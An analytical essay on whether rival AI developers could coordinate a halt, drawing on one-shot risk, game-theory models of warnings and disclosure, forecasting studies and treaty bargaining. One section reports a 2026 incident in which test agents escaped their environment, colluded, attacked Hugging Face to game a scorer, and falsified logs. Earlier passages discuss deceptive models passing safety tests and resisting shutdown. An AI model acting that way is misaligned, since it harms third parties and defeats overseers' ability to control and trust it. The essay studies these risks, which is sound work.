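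*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends this view with examples from spaceflight. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with a failing battery. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the radio link they needed to fix the mistake, and they never regained contact. Developers who plan to retrain or shut down a misbehaving AI also rely on a repair method, and a capable enough system might interfere with it.

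Tests couldn't reproduce the real conditions of the Mars Observer's flight. NASA lost the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but a vacuum chamber on Earth could not have reproduced eleven months without gravity.

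*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares AI development to launching a shoe company. The founders can redesign the shoe as often as they like, but they get one chance at making the company a success. The comparison responds to a common objection that AI researchers get many tries because most of their mistakes are harmless. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, fortifications that would have worked very well in that war. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, and France fell before it could correct the mistake.

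These examples show that a careful organisation can fail on its only try, but not how often that happens, because they were chosen for the essay as failures. Viking 1 had landed successfully and worked for six years before the faulty update. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, adds that people sometimes get very complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one.

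Carlsmith also points out that having only one try needn't be alarming. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water has only one try at not being poisoned, but nobody worries about it because poisoning is so unlikely. The important questions are how likely failure is and whether we can learn that from work on weaker systems. One reason we might not is that an AI system, unlike a failing valve, could actively work against attempts to discover its motives.

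Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding hostile aims. An honest model passes a safety test 95% of the time, while a clumsy deceiver passes 40% of the time. If the model passes, the probability of hostile aims falls to about 30%. But a skilled deceiver might pass 95% of the time, just like an honest model. The probability would then stay at 50% whatever the result, and the test couldn't settle the disagreement however many times the developer repeated it.

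Critics of the one-try argument reply that models may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* goes further and calls the sharp division between before and after "anti empirical". If results from existing systems can never count because they come from before the change, no experiment could alter the book's conclusion. The essay predicts that different skills will pass the human level at different times, while people use AI to strengthen their own defences and research. One reader comments that different conditions can still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

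I think that objection is right about the extreme version of the one-try view, which would also make a pause for experiments pointless. But it doesn't show that the results will carry over. The differences between America and Australia have little effect on most machines, but a system's ability to defeat its overseers is directly relevant to whether it would try. A Lawfare review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, which seems fair.

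### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists once faced a possible one-shot risk and settled it by calculation. In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory that built the bomb, took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, meanwhile, did the calculations. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found the reaction incredibly unlikely and that later calculations convinced him it was impossible. At the first test, in July 1945, he worried instead that the bomb wouldn't go off.

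The argument compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gain was larger. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this argument in a 1946 report. When they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger look worst, and they still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that a chain reaction in air was impossible with the bombs then under consideration.

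In 1959, after speaking to Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have abandoned the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been calculated at more than about three in a million. She wrote that the figure was slightly lower, so the work continued.

It is unclear whether Compton set this limit. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes in it repeat his 1956 book almost word for word. The number also varies between accounts, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. I would treat the limit as an illustration of a rule, not as evidence that anyone followed it.

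The rule is sensible for a danger that nobody can test. It sets the acceptable chance of disaster before anyone calculates the actual chance, and the project goes ahead only if the result is below that limit. But with such a low limit, the calculation has to be very reliable. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1%. That possibility alone adds ten in a million to the risk, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. The 1946 report called for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory. In a letter of October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater before the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

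The physicist Max Tegmark has asked AI companies to do a similar calculation, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. They would calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. Tegmark's own calculations put the probability that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%. But Bethe and his colleagues understood the forces between nuclei well enough to predict what would happen at temperatures nobody had ever produced. AI researchers have no comparable theory and, as Brundage notes, still struggle to understand how their models work inside. For now, a Compton constant for AI would mostly be a judgement expressed as a number. It might still be worth publishing, since rivals could compare their judgements, but it couldn't settle their disagreement as Bethe's work did.

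### How much can be learned in stages

How far the risk is one-shot also depends on how a disaster would happen. Carlsmith distinguishes between a single AI system that could take over by itself and groups of systems that could do so only together. The first time a single system has that ability is a true one-shot test, and people may not notice it happening. At the other extreme, many systems might each grab a little power over several years without coordinating, which would give people time to catch some of them, correct the problem and learn from it. Groups that can coordinate fall between these two cases, and one defence would be to keep the systems in them from communicating.

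So the number of tries isn't completely fixed. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any one system from ever being able to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. That seems more achievable if capabilities rise gradually and several developers have similar capabilities. If one developer automates its own research and pulls far ahead in a few months, there may be only one try.

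Developers can also find out what a system can do more easily than what it would choose to do. Brundage observes that the strongest argument for the safety of an AI system in 2025 was that it wasn't smart enough to do much harm. Developers can check that claim in stages by testing whether a model can break into computers or copy itself elsewhere, and they can do so while it still can't. These tests can miss an ability that the model hides or that testers fail to bring out, but they can warn developers when inability no longer guarantees safety. After that, safety depends on safeguards and on what the system is trying to do, and developers can't fully test either for a system that could defeat humans until they have built one.

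## Whether warnings would bring rivals together in time

Even if nobody can find the danger threshold without crossing it, people may see signs that it is near. A model might show dangerous abilities in a test, or get out of its test environment and do damage that its developer can still repair. People who want to wait for evidence before negotiating hope that such signs would frighten rivals into stopping together. But the developer that first sees a sign has to recognise it and convince its competitors, and they all have to agree on what to do before anyone builds a system that people can't control.

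### Why a rival's warning looks like a trick

Developers see most early warning signs in models that nobody outside their company can use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of AI competition, therefore assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. Until then, rivals cannot verify a warning, and it comes from a competitor that would benefit if they slowed down.

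*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies two rival labs. Each has a private early-warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab suspects that its rival is exaggerating the risk, even evidence of an imminent danger won't make both act.

Some invented numbers show how much suspicion can matter. Lab B thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. If it is, lab A's tests will detect the danger 80% of the time, and if it isn't, they will give a false alarm 10% of the time. If B trusts A to report honestly, a warning should raise B's estimate to 47%. But if B thinks A would also issue a warning half the time when its tests found nothing, to slow B down, the same warning should raise B's estimate to only about 15%. If B is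 willing to stop at 30%, it will stop if it trusts A and carry on if it doesn't, even if A's warning is honest.

The paper's first result is a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that something stays in its old state after the cause has gone, as steel can stay magnetised without the magnet. Labs that fear losing their position set their threshold for stopping so high that even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. They would get stuck there because a lab that lowers its threshold alone will stop more often than its rival and lose ground each time.

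A lab can also destroy trust by showing only its most alarming evidence. Suppose A runs 20 independent tests, each of which gives an alarming result 30% of the time if the model is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. If A names one test in advance and the result is alarming, B's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous should rise from 10% to 40%. If A runs all 20 and shows B only the most alarming result, B's estimate should rise to only about 15%, because even a safe model would produce at least one alarming result 64% of the time. A would do much better to show all 20 results. If six were alarming, B should be about 99% sure that the model is dangerous.

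The paper's second result is that selective disclosure of this kind undermines trust in shared evidence, and that a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify it. If rival B will have a similar model in a few weeks, it can soon repeat lab A's test, so A has little to gain from a false alarm. B can therefore take the warning seriously before it has finished checking. A lab that is a year ahead will probably find a new danger first, but it will also have the most trouble persuading others of it.

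### What disclosure does to a race

A warning about danger often reveals capability too. If a company announces that its model can break into well-defended computers, it also tells its rivals that the model is very good. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) works out what rivals do when they learn how strong the others are.

In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work takes resources away from the race, so a state's performance is k = x − s. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the states. State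 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1, and more than 99% of the time if m is 10.

This formula shows why a narrow gap is dangerous. In a race with m at 10, either of two evenly matched states can raise its chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points by cutting safety by 0.01. If the states are 0.5 apart, the same cut adds less than a tenth of a point. States therefore cut more corners when they discover they are close than when they discover they are far apart.

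Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer on average when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, public information made a race more dangerous, but the better performer always won. The working-paper version of the Emery-Xu study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, limits the 2016 result to highly decisive races.

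Uncertainty about a rival can keep a race going. Albert Einstein, quoted in Newsweek in 1947, said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the leading American AI companies are only a few months apart, and if AI can speed up its own development, a small lead might decide the outcome. These conditions are close to those in which disclosure does harm. They are also the conditions in which rivals could most easily check each other's warnings, so the race may be harder to stop when warnings are easier to believe.

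The model assumes that both states know exactly how much risk they add by cutting safety, so it doesn't cover uncertainty about the danger threshold. It also assumes that each state learns how capable its rival is without learning how to copy it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if rivals could copy everything. With illustrative figures, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and a common rule on how much they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. But a company whose business depends on being ahead is unlikely to volunteer for this, and anyone outside the group could also use the findings.

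Even a warning that everyone believes might not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster can raise every player's estimate of the danger and still change little, because coming second is worth almost nothing. It can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 10% if it builds the system and 20% if its rival does. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, building first lowers the developer's expected loss by 20. If a warning persuades it that the loss would be 400, building first lowers the expected loss by 40. The paper concludes that a warning helps only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as legal liability or a promise to share very large profits.

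### How far evidence moves honest sceptics

People who don't suspect a trick can still reject a warning because they have a different picture of how the world works. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that would bring two such groups together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed.

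Eleven sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI took part in the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were experts suggested by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, talked online and by video, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

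They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these would resolve by 2030. The final question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Part of that fall had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because attention from policymakers and the public had increased after the release of GPT-4.

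One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years without one would reassure the concerned group. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This is an average over both possible answers, so one of them could have a larger effect. But the two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's were about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies or AI systems actually seeking power.

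The participants generally understood each other's arguments, but their views still didn't converge. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but they disagreed about when it would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic's forecast was 2450, and the median concerned participant's was 2045.

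This was a small group of people chosen because they disagreed, and none of them was negotiating over an AI race. But it suggests that rivals who plan to wait for the evidence to produce agreement could wait a very long time. They may not need that much agreement. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

Later work by the Forecasting Research Institute confirms that events can correct some beliefs without changing others. In 2022, the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict a wide range of events. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risk and found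 no significant correlation, so the results gave neither side a reason to defer to the other about that risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on its current panel had both raised their expectations of AI's impact. In a survey one month later, the median expert put the chance at 62% that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) says forecasters disagreed about whether something far worse would follow, partly because some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. That September, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* still found that estimates of catastrophic risk "vary wildly".

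### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, rivals received a real warning. While OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, some of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In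 about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale.

The investigation mostly covered one week, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also says that, in drafting the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. Any voluntary warning system has this difficulty, since outsiders depend on the goodwill of the company they are checking.

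Under the early-warning model, the incident should have been unusually convincing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Outsiders saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. According to Amodei, similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so rivals could also compare this one with their own experience.

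Many people still thought OpenAI's story was a trick. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." Others told a Platformer writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, that the whole story was a marketing pitch. In response, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that a company gains little by showing that it lost control of its models and failed to notice for days. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that executives at other AI companies wanted more information. OpenAI said it would publish the details once its review was complete, which took until August 26. Some matters remained undisclosed even then, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging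 Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot". The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that companies might have to pace development. Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for deciding the industry must slow down, and said every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

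Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had misjudged the scale of the incident, the agents' aims and their efforts to hide what they were doing. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately. She thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to AI systems taking over.

Altman, Amodei and Cotra had all taken AI risk seriously before July, so their reactions reveal little about whether evidence can persuade sceptics. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay from that month surveying reactions, describes the economist Tyler Cowen as somewhat reassured because the attack did so little harm. The essay objects that a cancer's first symptom may be only a mild cough. When the essay appeared, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had not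 signed the employees' call for tools to pace development, though this doesn't show that the incident left their views unchanged.

Companies also drew lessons that suited them. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model, one that anybody can download, to analyse the attack, because leading American models refused to help. Within days, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for cyber defence. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, later signed a warning about AI-powered cyberattacks. But agreeing to prepare for attacks doesn't commit anyone to stop building more capable models. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts this kind of response. It suggests that if a terrorist used AI to make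 a biological weapon, AI companies might ask for permission to rush ahead with AI that could defend against pandemics.

### What everyone saw together

Unlike a private warning, a public incident can create common knowledge. This matters to a developer that would stop if its rivals did but doesn't know whether they would. The July incident gave such developers an occasion to say publicly that they would stop if others did, and the employees' statement appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its involvement.

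The forecasting study gives some support to this argument. For both sceptics and concerned participants, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. If a few respected people react to an incident, others may follow, so the incident could have a much larger effect than the evidence alone would. Members of each group could also reassure one another by staying calm.

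But an incident makes only the event common knowledge. In the summer of 2026, everyone knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, but people disagreed about whether the attack was a security failure, an argument for open models or a sign that development had to slow. Developers who wanted to stop together also had no agreed terms for doing so.

### When a warning is early enough

Rivals can use a warning only if they have time to recognise it, convince each other, agree on terms and put those terms into effect before the danger arrives. The July incident gives some idea of how long these steps can take. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on May 12. A team inside the company noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these findings were.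 A security alert led to the discovery on July 19, almost eight weeks after the team's observation. Outsiders published a detailed account five weeks later, 15 weeks after the first message. By then, rivals hadn't begun to negotiate a joint stop.

Those are long delays compared with some estimates of the time left. In August, Cotra thought agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company within six months. In September, Amodei worried that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet in 6 to 12 months. Both could be wrong about the dates, but if they are roughly right, a warning that took 15 weeks to establish used up more than half of the six months.

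Later warnings may also be harder to see. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden more from human investigators if they had aimed to. She isn't sure there will be another warning as clear. *The Lemoine Effect*, also from the book's website, adds that weak early alarms can dull people's reactions to stronger ones. The name refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a very severe warning, such as a pandemic made with the help of AI, could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while doing much less to slow its development.

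Governments could also lose the ability to act on a warning. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) recommends that they take fairly cheap steps now to keep the option of restraining AI later. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the hope that better AI will make a later pause more useful gives a reason to wait each year, until it is too late.

Rivals can shorten some of these delays in advance. They can give outside investigators access before an incident and agree on which results they will share, including the reassuring ones. They can also agree on what each will do if a warning comes. They would still have to recognise the warning and convince each other it was real, but they wouldn't have to start negotiating while the most capable developer was deciding whether to continue.

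## Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

A developer that knows it is ahead has little reason to accept terms that treat it as an equal. Before it knows who will lead, it might accept them, because it could end up behind and need them.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this idea to explain how self-interested people could all agree on a constitution. Someone voting on a single tax usually knows whether it will cost them money, but someone choosing the rule by which a country will decide all its taxes can't tell how often they will lose, so they have a selfish reason to want a rule that treats losers tolerably. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They thought the veil grew thicker as rules became more general and more permanent, because it became harder to foresee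 whom a rule would favour.

The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international regimes, the sets of rules that states share for problems such as fishing or pollution. States usually need everyone's consent to form a regime. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), Young expected them to care more about fair terms when they couldn't foresee their own positions. *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes this veil of uncertainty from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their own roles in society. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but can't predict how an arrangement will affect them over time. AI rivals are in that position. OpenAI, for example, doesn't know whether it will be ahead in three years.

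### What ignorance of position changes

Suppose two developers are racing. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. A joint stop is worth 30 to each. If r is the risk of catastrophe and p is a developer's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, racing is worth 100p(1 − r) − 100r to it. It therefore prefers the stop when:

r > (p − 0.3)/(1 + p)

| Chance of winning | Prefers the stop when the risk is above |
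|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 100% | 35% |

The 13% in the second row is also the risk above which stopping is better for the two developers combined. Their combined payoff is 100 − 300r if they race and 60 if they stop. A developer with an even chance of leading expects half of that total, so the choice that is best for itself is also best for the pair.

If the risk is between 13% and 35%, two developers with even chances of winning will both sign the agreement, but a developer that is certain to win will refuse. The danger is the same in both cases, and the only difference is that in the second case the developers know who is ahead.

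Bargaining early helps only if each developer accepts that it could fall behind. If each of two developers believes it has a 70% chance of winning, neither will stop until the risk passes 24%, and bargaining early doesn't correct this optimism.

### Paying the leader to stop

At a risk of 30%, a developer that is certain to lead expects 40 from racing, so it turns down a stop worth 30. The laggard expects to lose 30 if the race continues and to gain 30 from a stop, so stopping would leave it 60 better off. Both would gain if the laggard paid the leader any amount between 10 and 60 to stop.

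But the leader may not believe it will be paid. If the laggard pays after the stop, the leader has to give up its advantage first. The laggard can then catch up to the agreed level, after which the leader can no longer threaten to pull away and the laggard has little reason to keep paying. If the laggard instead pays everything at the start, the leader can keep the payment and start building again. Instalments limit what each side can lose, but they work only while the leader would still be ahead if it resumed development.

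It is also unclear what a laggard could offer in return. A company could hand over shares or computing power. A government that is behind in AI might offer trade concessions or military restraint, but it could later withdraw either.

If the developers sign while their chances of leading are even, neither has to pay the other. At a risk of 30%, racing is worth 5 to each and stopping is worth 30. One of them may later take the lead and be tempted to break the deal. They can reduce that temptation by agreeing at the outset that whoever is ahead when they stop will get 45 and the other 15. Each still expects 30 when it signs, but a developer certain of its lead would now prefer stopping at any risk above 27.5%, down from 35%.

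### Treaties signed before the science is settled

Economists have used models of environmental treaties to study whether negotiating early helps. In these models, every country gains when anyone cuts pollution, but each pays for its own cuts, so each is tempted to stay outside a treaty and benefit from the others' efforts. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries form coalitions more easily when they are alike, and that they are more alike before they learn how pollution will affect each of them. Early talks are therefore more likely to succeed, and better scientific information can leave the countries worse off.

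A three-country example shows how this happens. It uses the payoffs that Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, a later paper with the same main title, took from Na and Shin. Country i receives

bᵢ × (total cuts) − (its own cuts)²/2

where bᵢ is its benefit from each unit of cuts. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while outsiders choose what is best for themselves. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

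Suppose the three values of b are 1, 2 and 3, and nobody knows which country has which. Each country expects its own b to be 2. If all three sign, each cuts by 6, for a total of 18, and each expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one country leaves, the other two cut by 4 each and the leaver cuts by 2, for a total of 10. The leaver's expected payoff is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is no better than staying, so the treaty holds.

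Now suppose the countries learn their values before they negotiate. The country with b = 1 would get 18 − 18 = 0 inside the treaty and 10.5 outside it, because the other two would still cut by 5 each, so it stays out. The country with b = 2 would get 9.5 from a treaty with the remaining country and 10 without one, so it stays out too. No other pair can form a stable treaty either, so the three countries' combined payoff falls from 54 to 29.

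This result depends on what the countries don't know. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes distributional uncertainty, about who gains or loses, from systematic uncertainty, about something that affects everyone. Suppose the three countries all have the same b, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Learning b then reveals no differences between them that could make agreement harder. It lets them cut a little if the problem is mild and a lot if it is serious, which raises their average combined payoff from 54 to 67.5.

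Countries can also sign first and decide how much to cut after they have learned more. In the example, the combined payoffs are:

| What nobody knows at the start | Sign and act before learning | Sign before, act after | Sign and act after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most | 54 | 54 | 29 |
| How much everyone gains | 54 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

Signing first and acting later, as in an if-then commitment, does at least as well as the alternatives in both rows. But these figures assume that members don't leave when they learn who gains most. In the first row, the country with b = 1 would end up with nothing and regret signing.

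Side payments can also undo most of the harm from learning too soon. Once the three countries learn their values, the full treaty becomes stable again if the country with b = 3 pays the one with b = 1 anything from 10.5 to 13.5. Finus and Pintassilgo found that with suitable payments and ten or more countries, learning first gives the highest combined payoff even when the uncertainty is about who gains. Countries that differ a lot save more by cooperating, so they have more to share. With four to eight countries, signing and acting early is still best. An AI agreement would probably begin with a handful of parties, so the results for small groups are more relevant.

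Economists disagree about whether learning first helps, even for systematic uncertainty. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, found that learning about a danger common to all countries generally lowers their combined welfare. In their model, each country either pollutes or doesn't, and a treaty holds only at a size where one departure would make the remaining members stop cutting pollution. When pollution harms each country more, fewer members are needed to make cutting it worthwhile, so more serious problems get smaller treaties.

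Suppose each of ten countries gains 1 by polluting and loses 0.2 for every country that pollutes. Five will sign a treaty to stop polluting. If the loss is 0.5, only two will sign, so the treaty is weaker when the problem is more serious. If the two cases are equally likely and the countries learn which one they face before signing, an average of 3.5 countries sign and the combined payoff averages −18.5. If they sign without knowing, based on the average loss of 0.35, only three sign, but the combined payoff is slightly better, averaging −17.5.

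Other work weakens the case for hurrying. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended the three-country model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) used a climate model with realistic differences between regions, allowed payments between them, and reached much more positive conclusions about learning. Using the example of international cooperation on public health, the economist Richard Cooper suggested in 1989 that countries act together only once they have largely settled the facts.

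For AI, uncertainty about who will lead is distributional, while uncertainty about the danger threshold is mostly systematic, since every party would suffer if someone crossed it. These models therefore give some support for settling early who gets what, but not every detail, so that the parties can respond to what they learn about the danger. The comparison is imperfect because the countries in the models learn simply by waiting, without losing anything. AI developers learn who leads largely by racing, which could itself cause the disaster.

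### Long deals and hard bargaining

The veil of uncertainty is supposed to be thickest for rules that last, but parties also have more reason to fight over those rules. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then each decides whether to keep to it. States that care a lot about the future are less likely to cheat, because they would lose years of cooperation. But caring about the future also makes them hold out longer for better terms.

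In Fearon's main model, there are two possible deals, one better for each state, and each waits for the other to give in. Cooperation produces benefits worth 1 a year in total. Let d be the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, r the rate at which states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ what each loses every year without a deal. If the dispute isn't settled at once, the average delay is:

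d / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d))

With d at 1, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of settling within that year. If the discount rate is 2%, the average delay rises to five years and the chance of settling in the first year falls to 18%. These figures are for the slowest kind of equilibrium, and states may settle sooner. A patient state gains more from better terms because it values the later years more highly, and it loses less by giving in next year instead of this year.

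Fearon sees this reasoning in a memo that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955. Dulles thought the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military production indefinitely. The resulting bargaining power, he wrote, "should not be cheaply relinquished". The arms race was costly, but Dulles expected the Soviet Union to give way first. An American official who believed that chip shortages would eventually hold China back could make the same argument today.

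In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. They stopped holding out because everyone could see the deadline. The danger threshold for AI isn't visible in the same way and could arrive while both sides are still holding out, so negotiators would need to set their own deadline that neither side could easily postpone.

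Both arguments about lasting rules can be right. Suppose one version of an AI agreement gives the leader 0.2 a year more than another version does, and the laggard 0.2 a year less. A state that thinks it has an even chance of leading doesn't care which version it signs. A state that puts its chance at 70% expects 0.08 a year more from the version that favours the leader, and over a long agreement that difference may be worth bargaining hard for. A long agreement therefore makes bargaining easier if the extra years make it hard to predict who will benefit. The parties would probably argue hardest about terms whose effects they can already foresee, such as how many of its existing chips each side may keep.

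Fearon acknowledges that states can usually find more than two ways to write a deal. In models where they can propose any compromise and know each other's positions, they typically agree immediately. When each side is unsure what the other would accept, a long standoff is still possible, because a state can show that it is tough by waiting. Standoffs are less likely when the harm from having no deal is large compared with what is in dispute, so rivals who both feared a catastrophe next year would have good reason to settle their disagreements about chips.

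Hard bargaining can even be a good sign. If the United States and China spent months arguing over the details of a joint halt to AI development, that would suggest they expected it to bind them. States that expect everyone to cheat have no reason to hold out over the wording, and they may settle for vague promises.

### One side is already ahead

The United States and China are not equally likely to lead, so they would not be bargaining in complete ignorance of who will. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that what each signatory wants may depend heavily on the size of the gap. With the payoffs above, if the American government thinks its lead gives it a 70% chance of winning, it will refuse a plain joint stop until the risk passes 24%, while China would accept one at any risk above zero.

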